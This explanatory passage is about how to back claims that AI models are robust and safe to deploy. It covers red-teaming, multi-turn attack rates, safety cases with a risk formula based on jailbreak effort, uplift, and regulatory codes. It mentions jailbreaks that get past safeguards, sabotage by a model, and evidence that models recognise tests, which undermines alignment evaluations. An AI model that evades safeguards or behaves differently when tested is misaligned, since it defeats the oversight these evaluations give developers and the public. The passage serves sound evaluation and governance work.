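Claiming that a model resists attackers requires evidence that people or programs tried to break its safeguards, adapting their attacks as they went, and failed. The claim should state the attacker's goal, access and budget, as in the cost-based tests described earlier. It applies only to the version tested and weakens as new attack techniques appear. A good benchmark score isn't enough to establish such a claim, although failures on the benchmark can refute it.

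Developers already use both kinds of test. According to Business Standard, Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, and OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews. Readers can use both sets of results only if the developer reports them separately. A single rate that pools 10,000 easy prompts with 100 expert attacks would barely change even if every attack succeeded.

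Cisco wants developers to publish multi-turn attack success rates with every release, broken down by the attacker's strategy. It also proposes a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models it tested. But a model on which 80% of both kinds of attack succeeded would not trigger a review, so the rule also needs a limit on the rates themselves.

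### Safe to deploy

To judge whether a system is safe to deploy, a developer has to estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power often present this judgment as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that AI safety cases rest on assumptions about testing that developers may not have examined enough, and that developers should state and justify these assumptions. It treats existing and future models separately because developers can't test a future model and can only infer its capabilities from existing ones.

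*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. A red team tries to evade the safeguards to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. The developer uses this to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would deter, and therefore how much risk would remain.

A simplified version shows how the steps connect:

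expected extra incidents per year = A × q(t) × Δ.

Here A is the number of people who would seek the model's help to cause a certain kind of disaster, and q(t) is the share of them willing to spend the t hours it takes to get past the safeguards. Δ is how much the model's help raises each person's chance of succeeding. The table uses invented values, with A = 200 and Δ = 0.1 percentage points.

| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | Share who would persist | Expected extra incidents |
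|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5% | One in 100 years |
| 5 hours | 40% | One in 12.5 years |
| Almost none, because someone has published a jailbreak | 100% | One in 5 years |

The violation rate on D does not appear in the formula. A benchmark can still contribute, for example by showing that an update hasn't disabled a safeguard the red team tested. But the result depends mainly on t, and the time a red team takes is an uncertain estimate of t because real attackers may know a quicker method. The last row also shows why an argument made before release can fail later. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep estimating the risk during deployment so that it can respond to new threats.

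Estimating Δ requires different evidence. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call Δ harmful capability uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would provide has a Δ close to zero, however easily it works. In their position paper, they argue that AI safety research relies too much on static benchmarks, outside annotations and red-teaming. They call for studies that measure uplift with human users, but do not supply the missing values of Δ.

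Developers' published safety arguments are often incomplete. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for reporting results on dangerous capabilities, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety. That explanation is what readers most need, because some of the results seem strong, and strong results on these tests would suggest more danger.

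Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes closer to a safety case on sabotage by the model itself. It divides the argument into numbered claims, including one about what earlier models and training incentives would lead people to expect and another about the results of alignment tests. Critics can therefore address one claim at a time. For instance, evidence that models recognise tests weakens the claim about alignment tests much more than the one about training incentives.

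Governments are working on common methods for producing this evidence. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes how an international network of AI safety institutes has refocused on the science of evaluation. The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign it. For the most capable models, it lists benchmarks among several evaluation methods, including red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Under the code, testers should match the skill and resources that people misusing the model would realistically have, and examine whether anyone could get around the safeguards. Before release, the developer must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and under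 what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.
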